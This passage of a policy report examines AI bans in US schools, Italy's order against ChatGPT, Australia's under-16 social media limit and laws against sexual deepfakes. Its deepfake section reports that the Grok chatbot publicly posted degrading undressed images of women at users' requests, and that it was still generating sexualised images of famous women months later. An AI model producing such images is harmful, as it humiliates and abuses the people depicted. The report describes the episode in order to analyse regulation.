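| Teachers | May use AI for planning and administration, but not for grading or decisions about students | May use AI on district devices |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year, with an advisory report due in April 2027 | 2026–27 school year, with committee recommendations due by its end |

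New York also bars companion chatbots, which offer emotional support or company, in every grade. Its high schools may apply to join five pilot programmes, with a combined limit of 50,000 students and no more than five classes per school. Students in the pilots get little time with the tools; a student using Quill, a reading and writing tool, gets 15 minutes a week, for example. All high school students are also supposed to take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and what can go wrong with it.

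The exemption for teachers has annoyed some students. In *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, Gould (2026) spoke to a Brooklyn student whose health class had slides with AI-generated captions that were "genuine gibberish". Teachers may make such slides because the moratorium covers only AI that students use themselves.

### From blocking a website to blocking a feature

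A district can still block a standalone chatbot much as it did in 2023. Los Angeles uses a web filter called Lightspeed, which sorts sites and apps into categories and blocks everything in the AI category. The filter also works on a student's own computer, but only while the student is signed in to a district account. After signing out, the student can use any chatbot, and the district has no rule against it.

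A web filter is much less useful when AI is one feature of a product that schools want to keep. Examples in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) include design software, translation apps and programs that read text aloud. If a maths site adds a button that gives AI-written hints, the hints may come from the same web address as the exercises, so blocking that address would remove both. The district then has to find a setting that turns off the button, persuade the vendor to add one, or drop the product.

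New York took this approach with the 38 products. At the press conference on 2 September, an adviser to the mayor said that AI features would be turned off where possible and that products whose AI could not be turned off would be removed. The city removed Amira, an AI reading tutor in more than 200 schools, because it could not work without AI, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). Magma Math turned off its AI hints two days after the mayor's announcement and got permission to continue a month later. All In Learning, which makes tests, had disabled its AI grading before officials called.

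Several other companies did not understand why they were on the list. The makers of Wordly, a translation tool, said it used no generative AI, and HMH, a large publisher, said none of its listed products had AI that students could use. The education department did not explain how it had decided what to list. Outsiders could not easily check either side's claim, and it is not always clear what counts as generative AI. Predictive text, for example, used to run on simpler software, but some versions now use generative models.

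A list like this also goes out of date because vendors add AI features in routine updates. A product that was acceptable in September may contain a chatbot by October. Samuels told vendors that they must report such changes. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, wanted more control at the source, because otherwise teachers would have to work out which software breaks the rules.

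### The dispute with Google

Most vendors gave in because New York is a huge customer. Google did not, and schools would find Google much harder to replace. Its Chromebooks are in about 80% of US classrooms, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*. Many schools also use its software to hand out and collect homework.

Google's search engine puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many results. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the summaries, but students could still read them. Even with the Search service turned off for school accounts, users could still get AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out, according to Google's help page *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*.

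In early November Google said that it would turn off Gemini and search for schools by default and let administrators turn each back on. But a Google vice-president said that search and AI were "deeply integrated" and that students would lose search if their schools banned AI, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles board member, called this an effort to hold districts "hostage", as quoted in Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026).

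Google has said little about the reasons for its position. A former employee, Tracy Pizzo, suggested a legal motive in New England Public Media's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Online publishers had sued Google, arguing that AI Overviews and search were separate products, and the judge had treated them as one. A switch that separated them for schools might undermine that ruling in Google's favor. Antitrust experts were not entirely convinced by this explanation but did not rule it out.

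The districts found ways to hide the summaries without Google's help. The summaries disappeared from Los Angeles school devices in mid-November, probably through a third-party filter, and Fairfax County in Virginia built browser plug-ins to remove them. New York had blocked them by 3 December, using a method it would not disclose, according to Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026). Some parents said their children could still see them. A school only needs to keep the summary off the student's screen, though Google may be right that it cannot easily run search without AI. These workarounds could fail if Google changes the page or carries out its threat to withdraw search in the new year, and New York is considering other search engines.

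### Catching AI-written homework

These filters don't affect what students do at home on their own devices. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that most American teenagers use chatbots for help with school. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what students know. When Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, gave Google's AI search features 180 homework assignments, they completed all of them.

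New York treats AI cheating like plagiarism, with penalties up to suspension, but a teacher first has to prove the cheating. Many teachers use AI-text detectors, which estimate from wording patterns whether a model wrote a text. A detector can miss AI writing or flag honest work, which is the more serious error for the student.

Early detectors often missed AI-written text and flagged human writing. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and it withdrew the tool within six months. If 300 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, that detector would flag 78 of them and 63 of the 700 human-written ones, so nearly half of the accused students would be innocent. The rate of false accusations was much higher for some groups. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students (*GPT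 detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

Some newer detectors are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors and found that the best had false positive and false negative rates near zero. But if 600,000 students in a large district each handed in one honest essay, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 6,000 essays. The score also gives a teacher little to show an angry parent. One New York student told Gould that a teacher had accused her of using AI on an essay, and that her father had responded with the document's editing history. An editing history is probably better evidence than a detector's score, though a student can fake one by typing out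 a chatbot's answer.

### Switching the feature off at the provider

In June 2025, Chinese AI companies including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot disabled their chatbots' ability to answer questions from photographs during gaokao exam hours, Bloomberg reported. About 13 million students take the gaokao, the national college entrance exam. The shutdown meant that a student who smuggled a phone into the hall could not photograph a question and get an answer from those apps.

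The companies turned the feature off for everyone, so they did not have to work out who was cheating. This was tolerable because the exam lasts only a few days and its hours are known in advance. Homework goes on all year, so the same approach would either stop every adult in the country from asking questions with photos or require the companies to check users' ages. Turning off the feature also would not have stopped anyone from running an open-weight model on a laptop.

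American schools could have a narrower version of this. Students sign in to Google with school accounts, so Google could in principle turn off AI for those accounts without changing search for everyone else. This is roughly what the districts are asking for.

### Whether a pause helps students

Critics say the bans leave students unprepared for jobs that will require AI. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise and used to lead Chicago's schools, thinks poor children will lose most, because better-off families will teach their children to use AI at home. He also doubts that a ban is feasible, and in an interview with K-12 Dive compared it to removing added sugar from food.

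Supporters answer that children need to learn to think before they use tools that do some of the thinking for them. Friedler, who teaches computer science at Haverford College, has seen students pass introductory courses with AI coding tools and then stare at blank screens when later assignments were too hard for the tools. She and Turner Lee also use the equity argument to support bans, noting that wealthy Silicon Valley schools restricted phones early and arguing that poorer children deserve the same protection from AI.

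Both supporters and opponents of bans can cite Estonia's experience. The country gave students in their last two years of school a version of ChatGPT designed to support reasoning rather than provide answers. After a year, Brookings reports, teachers were saving 1.8 hours a week on administration, but 73.4% of them agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. The 73.4% figure reflects teachers' impressions rather than measured learning, but it is a worrying result for a tool built to avoid this problem.

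A Stanford review of 1,686 papers, which Education Week covered in November 2026, found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This fits New York's distinction between supervised tutoring tools and open-ended chatbots better than it fits a total ban. However, 52 studies are very few for so many ages, subjects and products.

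A pause could give districts time to collect their own evidence. New York's arrangements for this look weak so far. The city had not started its pilots by early October or rolled out its AI literacy course by December. Because the ban covers every school up to eighth grade, the city cannot compare younger students who use AI with those who do not. Researchers could compare New York with other districts, as they did for phone bans, but one school year is short for that. Josh Golin, who leads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said in The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* that a year was "not nearly enough time" and that companies should have to prove their products work.

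The bans have been more useful as pressure on vendors. Magma Math and All In Learning changed their products within days, which New York City's deputy chief information officer attributed to money, since the city buys only software that meets its policies. Smaller districts have less buying power but may still benefit, because a company that has built an off switch to satisfy New York can offer it to every customer. More large districts may soon make similar demands. About half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election had pledged to support a three-year moratorium, according to *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026).

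### Compliance since September

Neither New York nor Los Angeles appears to have published figures on whether students use AI less than before. The reports so far are anecdotal, such as those from parents whose children could still see Google's summaries. New York has mostly relied on trust. Mamdani said at the announcement that he expected teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules.

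Los Angeles could fairly easily produce some data on how well its block works. The district's technology chief says its filter records which apps students use on district devices "to the second", and the district plans to share that information with families, teachers and the board. Those records would show whether the block works on school laptops. They would not cover students who use a chatbot on their phones for the same homework, so a fall in recorded use could partly reflect students switching devices.

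## Two national access bans: ChatGPT in Italy and social media for under-16s in Australia

Like a school district, a national government does not control people's own devices, so it has to act on the company that provides a service to withdraw it. Italy did this with ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and Australia has done it with social media accounts for under-16s since December 2025.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

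On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which lets a national authority restrict or ban a company's use of personal data.

Ten days earlier, a data leak at OpenAI had exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. In its press release, printed by VareseNews (2023), the authority objected above all that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI had also not told people it was doing so. The authority added that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms excluded children under 13.

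OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and told the authority it wanted to find a solution, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It blocked access because it could hardly run a chatbot without processing what users typed. The order did not forbid people in Italy to use ChatGPT, and they could get around the block with a VPN.

In April the authority announced, in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, what OpenAI would have to change by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had published a notice about the personal data it used for training and a form that let people in Europe opt out, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It also let people ask it to delete false statements about them, which it said it had no technical means of correcting. Returning Italian users had to click a button confirming that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a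 parent's consent. New users had to enter their date of birth.

None of this required OpenAI to retrain its model, and a 12-year-old could pass the age check by lying. Still, within a month the authority had won an opt-out for all of Europe.

The Italian authority achieved much less with the fine that followed. In a decision dated November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judge ruled only on a point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under the GDPR, the regulator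 in a company's European home country normally leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation. The court therefore did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on people's data without asking them, which was the question behind the original order.

### What Italian programmers did during the block

The block was sudden and applied to one country, which made it useful to economists. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University studied its effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because GitHub records the time of every public change.

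In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used difference-in-differences, as in the phone studies, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available. Their preferred measure of output was the release, a finished version of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, roughly half the average of 2.4%, on the Monday and Tuesday after the block.

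Releases are rare, though. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimate means that their combined releases fell from around 23 a day to around 12. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no effect. The drop in releases was no longer detectable from the Wednesday onwards.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had lost a day or two finding ways around the block. To check, they used data from the rest of the EU to estimate what internet use in Italy would have been without the block. Searches for VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on the Monday and 21 points above it on average over the week. These points are on Google's scale, which sets each country's peak at 100, so they don't measure the share of Italians looking for a VPN.

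The researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of its unlisted ones, called bridges, was about 9% higher that week. The researchers suggest that bridges made it harder for OpenAI to detect Tor users. This seems doubtful, because a bridge hides Tor from the user's own internet provider, while the website sees the address where the traffic leaves Tor, whether or not the user entered through a bridge. The VPN searches are better evidence of circumvention, but they don't show that anyone connected successfully, and nobody knows how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

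A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first version. It covered over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. It also replaced releases as a headline measure with whether a user had produced anything on a given day, and the block had no significant overall effect on this. Italian users did close about a third fewer "issues", which are bug reports and requests that other people file.

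The new version also found that less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Those whose accounts dated from 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something on the two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think these users may have been wasting time on ChatGPT's wrong answers, which experienced programmers spot sooner, but they admit that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. The effect shrank after two days, perhaps because people had regained access.

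*Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The estimates range from a halving of one kind of output to no overall change, depending on who and what the researchers counted, so they don't support a precise figure for the ban's effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky's data also end within two weeks of the block, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Programmers depend on AI far more now, so the same block would probably disrupt them more.

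### A provider that would not cooperate

In January 2025 the Garante tried the same approach on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. The Garante asked what personal data the chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

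The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which made it harder for new users to install. But people who already had the app could keep using it, and many could still reach the website. DeepSeek had also released its main model with open weights, so Italians could use copies that sent no data to China. Those copies would resolve the privacy complaint, but no order to DeepSeek could have removed them.

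The GDPR gave the authority the same formal powers over both companies. But OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and DeepSeek apparently did not much care, so the authority had to depend on app stores and internet providers to act against DeepSeek.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's parliament passed its social media age limit in November 2024, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty.

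The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, named ten platforms it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. If a company disagrees, a court has to decide. The ban excludes online games and messaging services such as WhatsApp. Children can still watch YouTube without signing in, because the law restricts accounts rather than viewing.

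Parliament did not prescribe a method of checking ages. The regulator's guidance said platforms should find and remove existing underage accounts, stop children from opening new ones and handle appeals fairly. It also said that asking users for their age is not enough on its own. Most platforms can choose among three methods:

- checking an identity document, which is the most accurate but makes users hand over sensitive data (the Act forbids platforms to make government ID the only option)
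- estimating age from a selfie, which takes seconds but is least reliable close to the cutoff
- inferring age from what the platform already knows, such as a user's friends, posts and the age of the account

If software that estimates age from faces is typically wrong by a year and a half, it will catch nearly every 11-year-old but let many 15-year-olds through and lock out many 17-year-olds. A platform can set the threshold higher and ask borderline users for documents, but then more adults have to prove their age. Children can also repeat the checks until they pass. When the regulator announced investigations in March 2026, it said platforms had allowed this, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*.

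The maximum fine was originally about A$50 million. Parliament has since doubled it to A$99 million (US$69.5 million), and in November 2026 the government said it was preparing to sue some of the largest platforms, according to CNA's *Reddit blasts Australia's 'inept' social media ban as court challenge begins*.

### How many children lost their accounts

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first days of the ban. Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts* reports that Julie Inman Grant, who heads the regulator, pointed out that Australia has only 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. She presented this as a sign of success, but the total is a poor measure of how many children the ban kept off social media, because one child can have accounts on several platforms, or several on the same one, and can open another after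 losing the first.

Surveys show a much smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which Stanford's Social Media Lab helped design, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Of every 100 children, 37 had an account both times, 13 had lost or given up all their accounts, and 5 had gained one.

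Use fell even less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Of the 13 children in every 100 who no longer had an account, 10 still used at least one of the platforms without an account of their own. YouTube accounts for much of this, since nearly three-quarters of all the children still watched it. The government can fairly reply that it mainly wanted to keep children away from features such as personalised recommendations, likes and notifications, many of which require an account. But a child who watches YouTube on a parent's account still gets personalised recommendations, though some may be based on what the parent watches.

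Most of the children who kept accounts had not needed to outwit anyone. The eSafety Commissioner asked them why they still had one, and they could give several reasons:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children with an account |
|---|---|
| A platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
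| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

University researchers found much the same as the regulator, which has some interest in blaming the platforms. A team at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents over a similar period and found little change in how much they used social media (University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026)). More than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts, according to Switzer, a finance site that published an analysis of the study. Two-thirds had encountered some form of age check, usually just a question about their age.

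Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed flat among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. To isolate the law's effect, the Newcastle team compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. They found no convincing difference, but they could easily have missed a modest one because they had only 408 participants, few of whom were close to their sixteenth birthday.

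These surveys may already be somewhat out of date. On 6 December 2026 Meta announced it had removed 1,536,000 underage accounts from Facebook and Instagram since the ban began (Reuters' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). About half of the removals had come since July, and Meta credited better AI detection. The accounts removed since July had either stayed open through the first seven months of the ban or were new, which fits the survey results. It is unclear whether fewer children have accounts now than in April, because neither survey has published later figures.

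### Where children went, and whether they feel better

In the regulator's survey, the share of children using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% after the ban began, and the share playing online games daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. More children also used Pinterest, which the ban does not cover, and Reddit, which it does. Newspapers had reported a rush of downloads of lesser-known apps such as Lemon8 and RedNote, but by March under 2% of children were using either one. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

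Some of these shifts may not be due to the law. The first survey fell at the end of the Australian school year and the second in the middle of a term, when children have more reason to message classmates. Neither survey included a comparison group of children outside Australia.

Parents seem to know less than before about their children's social media use. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Perhaps some parents assumed the law had solved the problem, or children became more secretive.

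The eSafety Commissioner found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general well-being. About 65% of children said the law had not affected them, 20% said it had affected them badly and 12% said it had benefited them. Before the ban, 44% had expected it to affect them badly. One teenager had worried about losing the Snapchat group their coworkers used to swap shifts.

These results are very weak evidence on whether social media harms children, because so few children gave up their accounts. Only 13% went from having an account to having none. Even if losing every account raised a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, a worthwhile gain, the average would rise by about 0.026, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The gain per child may also be smaller. Bilston, Brown and colleagues note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*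 (2026) that earlier reviews found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. The same group is tracking young Australians' mental health over four rounds of surveys, described in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (2026), but it will face the same difficulty unless compliance improves.

The most encouraging result for supporters is that children's agreement with the statement "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. Fewer parents also felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Many parents supported a national limit because it is hard for one family to refuse alone. If children believe that fewer of their friends are on Instagram, it is easier for them to stay off it, even if they overestimate how many have left. But publicity about the law could have caused this change even if no accounts were closed, and the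 change may fade if children notice that their friends are still there.

### The High Court challenge

Parents' support for the ban stayed at about 68% through the first three months. Parliament responded to poor compliance by strengthening the law. The main threat to the ban is now a High Court challenge from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a group led by a Libertarian state politician. The court heard the challenge in November 2026 and had not announced a decision by early December.

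Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but the High Court has found that it implies a freedom of political communication. A law can limit that freedom if the limit is justified. Reddit argues that the age limit stops teenagers from posting about politics or questioning politicians, while anyone without an account can still see most of the harmful content. Reddit's lawyer said that if the government objects to particular features of social media, it should regulate those features.

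The judges seemed to doubt that teenagers would lose much. They suggested that under-16s could talk politics by email or WhatsApp, and one said young people had influenced politics for centuries before social media, according to HeadTopics' *High Court hears Reddit and Digital Freedom Project challenge*. Government lawyers called the law a modest and justified restriction.

Poor compliance could hurt the government here as well. In its written case, Reddit cited the number of children who had evaded the checks as evidence that the law does not achieve its purpose (HeadTopics' *Reddit and Digital Freedom Project Challenge Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban*). A platform that checks ages badly therefore adds to the evidence against the law, even if unintentionally.

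### Why OpenAI complied faster than the platforms

Italy and Australia both put the legal duty on companies rather than users. OpenAI only had to block connections from Italy, whoever the user was. Social media platforms in Australia, however, have to identify under-16s among millions of adults, and every method they use will misjudge some people's ages.

The bans also differ in how much effort it took to get round them. Italians needed a VPN, which takes a few minutes to set up and is forbidden by many employers on work computers. Half of the Australian children with accounts said that a platform had never asked them to prove their age. Few of them used VPNs, probably because they had little need for one. If platforms start checking properly, more children will look for workarounds. A VPN may help them less than it helped Italians, since a platform can also judge an account by its history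 and friends, which a VPN doesn't change.

OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, because meeting the authority's terms would end the ban. It probably worried more about other European regulators copying the order than about losing revenue in Italy. Those regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks of the order. OpenAI's Italian revenue was small, and the company later said that the €15 million fine was nearly twenty times what it had earned there during the relevant period.

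For social media companies, complying with the Australian law means losing young users until they turn 16, and better age checks won't bring those users back sooner. Their main reason to comply is the threat of a A$99 million fine, which is less than four hours of Meta's 2024 revenue. They may also have a reason to enforce the ban poorly, because countries from Britain to Malaysia are adopting similar limits and a ban that worked smoothly in Australia would encourage more countries to follow.

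Australia could get more leverage by tying the age limit to product design. In March 2026 it introduced rules aimed at features such as infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end. If a platform could keep its younger users by removing such features, it would have an incentive to change, as OpenAI did. But the government would then have to accept that children stay on social media, in a form it considers less harmful.

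## Bans on sexual and election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Governments have tried to ban sexual deepfakes, which show someone naked or in a sexual act without their consent, and election deepfakes, which misrepresent candidates or officials during a campaign. Almost nobody defends sexual deepfakes in public. Election deepfakes are harder to separate from political satire, and governments have had trouble defending bans on them in US courts.

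### Nudification apps and their customers

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. An image model trained on a huge number of pictures of bodies invents a body to fit the pose and joins it to the real face. A classmate or an employer may not be able to tell that the picture is fake. The user needs one photograph and no technical skill. By 2023, girls in at least nine countries were discovering that boys at their schools had made such pictures of them, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

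The largest count of these tools is in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online abuse and extremism. It found 181 websites, which together had 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. One site had over 9 million. Most of the sites offer a few free pictures and then charge about a dollar or less for each one.

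The 40 million figure probably overstates the number of people making fake nudes. Someone who visits three sites counts three times, and ISD included face-swapping and photo-editing sites that have other uses but lack safeguards. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tracks a narrower group of sites. It counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudifiers in October 2025, while ISD's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month. Most of that gap is probably due to which sites each counted.

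About half the visits to the ten largest sites ISD studied were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or had saved it. Another quarter came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites and under 4% from social media. Removing the sites from search results would make them harder for new customers to find but would do less to keep existing customers from returning.

### The Grok episode

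Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began replying to women's photographs by publicly asking Grok to undress the women or alter the pictures in degrading ways. Grok posted its edited picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. Users no longer had to find a specialist website or distribute the picture themselves.

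ISD found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. More than half were posted in the roughly two weeks up to 11 January. Some threads became more vulgar as users competed to humiliate the woman. ISD concluded that many of these users wanted her to know about the abuse, which a private nudification app does not offer.

X limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people in images on 14 January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications and data protection regulators opened parallel investigations, and the European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened a formal inquiry into X, The Journal reported.

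Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The peak must have been around 15,000 a day, so the daily rate in March was about 3% of the peak. ISD thought Grok had stopped producing the pictures by then. But *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

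It is hard to know how much of the fall the safeguards caused. Most of the requests had been posted by 11 January, three days before X added the stricter safeguards. The paywall, bad publicity and fading novelty may also have contributed. The posts are only requests for pictures, and nobody outside xAI can count how many Grok refused. Still, a company that runs a model on its own servers was able to stop most of a harmful use within a few weeks.

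### Whom each law makes responsible

Legislators have tried nearly every available enforcement point against sexual deepfakes. The table lists the main British, American and EU rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | People who make the images or ask for them | No creating or requesting intimate images of adults without consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
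| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | People who publish the images | No knowing publication without consent | Signed 19 May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, platform part | Websites and apps that host users' posts | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Enforced since 19 May 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Suppliers of nudification tools | No providing the tools | Became law 29 April 2026 |
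| EU AI Act, as amended | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | No supplying or using systems for this purpose, and safeguards on others that could easily do it | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

Criminal penalties target the people who make and share deepfakes, whom most people consider responsible. But police have to identify the offender, who may be anonymous or abroad, and they usually learn of the crime only after the picture has spread. Britain's creation offence applies even if the picture never leaves the maker's phone, but in practice someone still has to find it there.

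The Take It Down Act targets publication and does not restrict private creation. It covers both real and AI-generated images, according to the law firm Finnegan. The removal duty applies to services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, so it reaches well beyond social media. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. In May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make one. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. A platform that ignored a thousand valid requests could owe up to about $53 million if each counted as a separate offence.

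If the law requires platforms to remove these images, victims don't have to persuade them to act. But a victim has to find the image first, and a whole school can see it in an afternoon, before the 48-hour deadline for removal. Digital rights groups also warned that people would use takedown requests against lawful posts, because platforms rushing to meet the deadline have little reason to check complaints carefully.

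Banning the supply of the tools acts earlier than either approach. If the ban works, there is no picture to find or remove. Britain and the EU have both chosen this, though the British law is too new to judge its effects.

### What the EU ban covers

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, is the most detailed of these laws. It bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that aren't advertised as nudifiers.

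A supplier breaks the rule by selling or releasing a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the rule by supplying a system meant for something else if the banned output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", getting that output takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Suppose a company sells a photo editor that lets customers try on clothes virtually. If the editor has no filter and customers can regularly get nude pictures of their colleagues by typing "no clothes", the company breaks the rule, even though it meant to sell a fashion tool. If it filters such requests and their obvious rephrasings, and blocks new workarounds when people report them, it probably complies, even though a determined user sometimes succeeds.

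The ban reaches general image generators such as Grok through this second route. Regulators only have to show that the result was predictable and repeatable and that the safeguards were poor, not that xAI wanted people to undress strangers. The regulation lists measures a company might take, including removing explicit pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. These measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or make it sufficiently unlikely. That standard will presumably tighten as filters improve, so a company will have to keep updating any filter it installs in 2026.

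The regulation's ban does not cover cartoons, depictions of invented people, medical images, or retouching the background of an existing nude. It also allows a realistic picture that strips someone to their underwear, as long as it shows no intimate parts or explicit activity. Soares mentions AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie that spread online before the June vote on the law. The ban would probably not cover those images or many of the edits that people asked Grok to make.

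Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A company whose product is meant to make intimate images must be able to collect that consent and prove it. The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how a company would do this. A ticked box doesn't prove that the person pictured ticked it. A live selfie matched to the uploaded face would be better evidence, but the company would then hold sensitive data on everyone who appears in its pictures.

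### Private users

The AI Act exempts "purely personal non-professional activity", in the wording reproduced by Osborne Clarke, which news reports have overlooked in describing the ban as applying to anyone who uses a nudifier. The ban covers a photographer who nudifies clients in the course of business, but probably not a 15-year-old who does it to a classmate at home.

The exemption may not cover material posted publicly online. EU judges have held under data protection law that such posting is not a purely personal activity, and they might reason the same way here. If the exemption does apply, the case falls to criminal law, which still varies between member states. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires them to criminalise AI-made sexual images, at least when people publish them. The AI Act is mainly meant to stop the 15-year-old from finding a tool at all.

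### App stores and search engines

That aim depends partly on companies that did not make the tools. In its information requests of 2 December, the Commission asked the app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. It also asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* explains that the Commission considers app stores to be often the main route to these apps.

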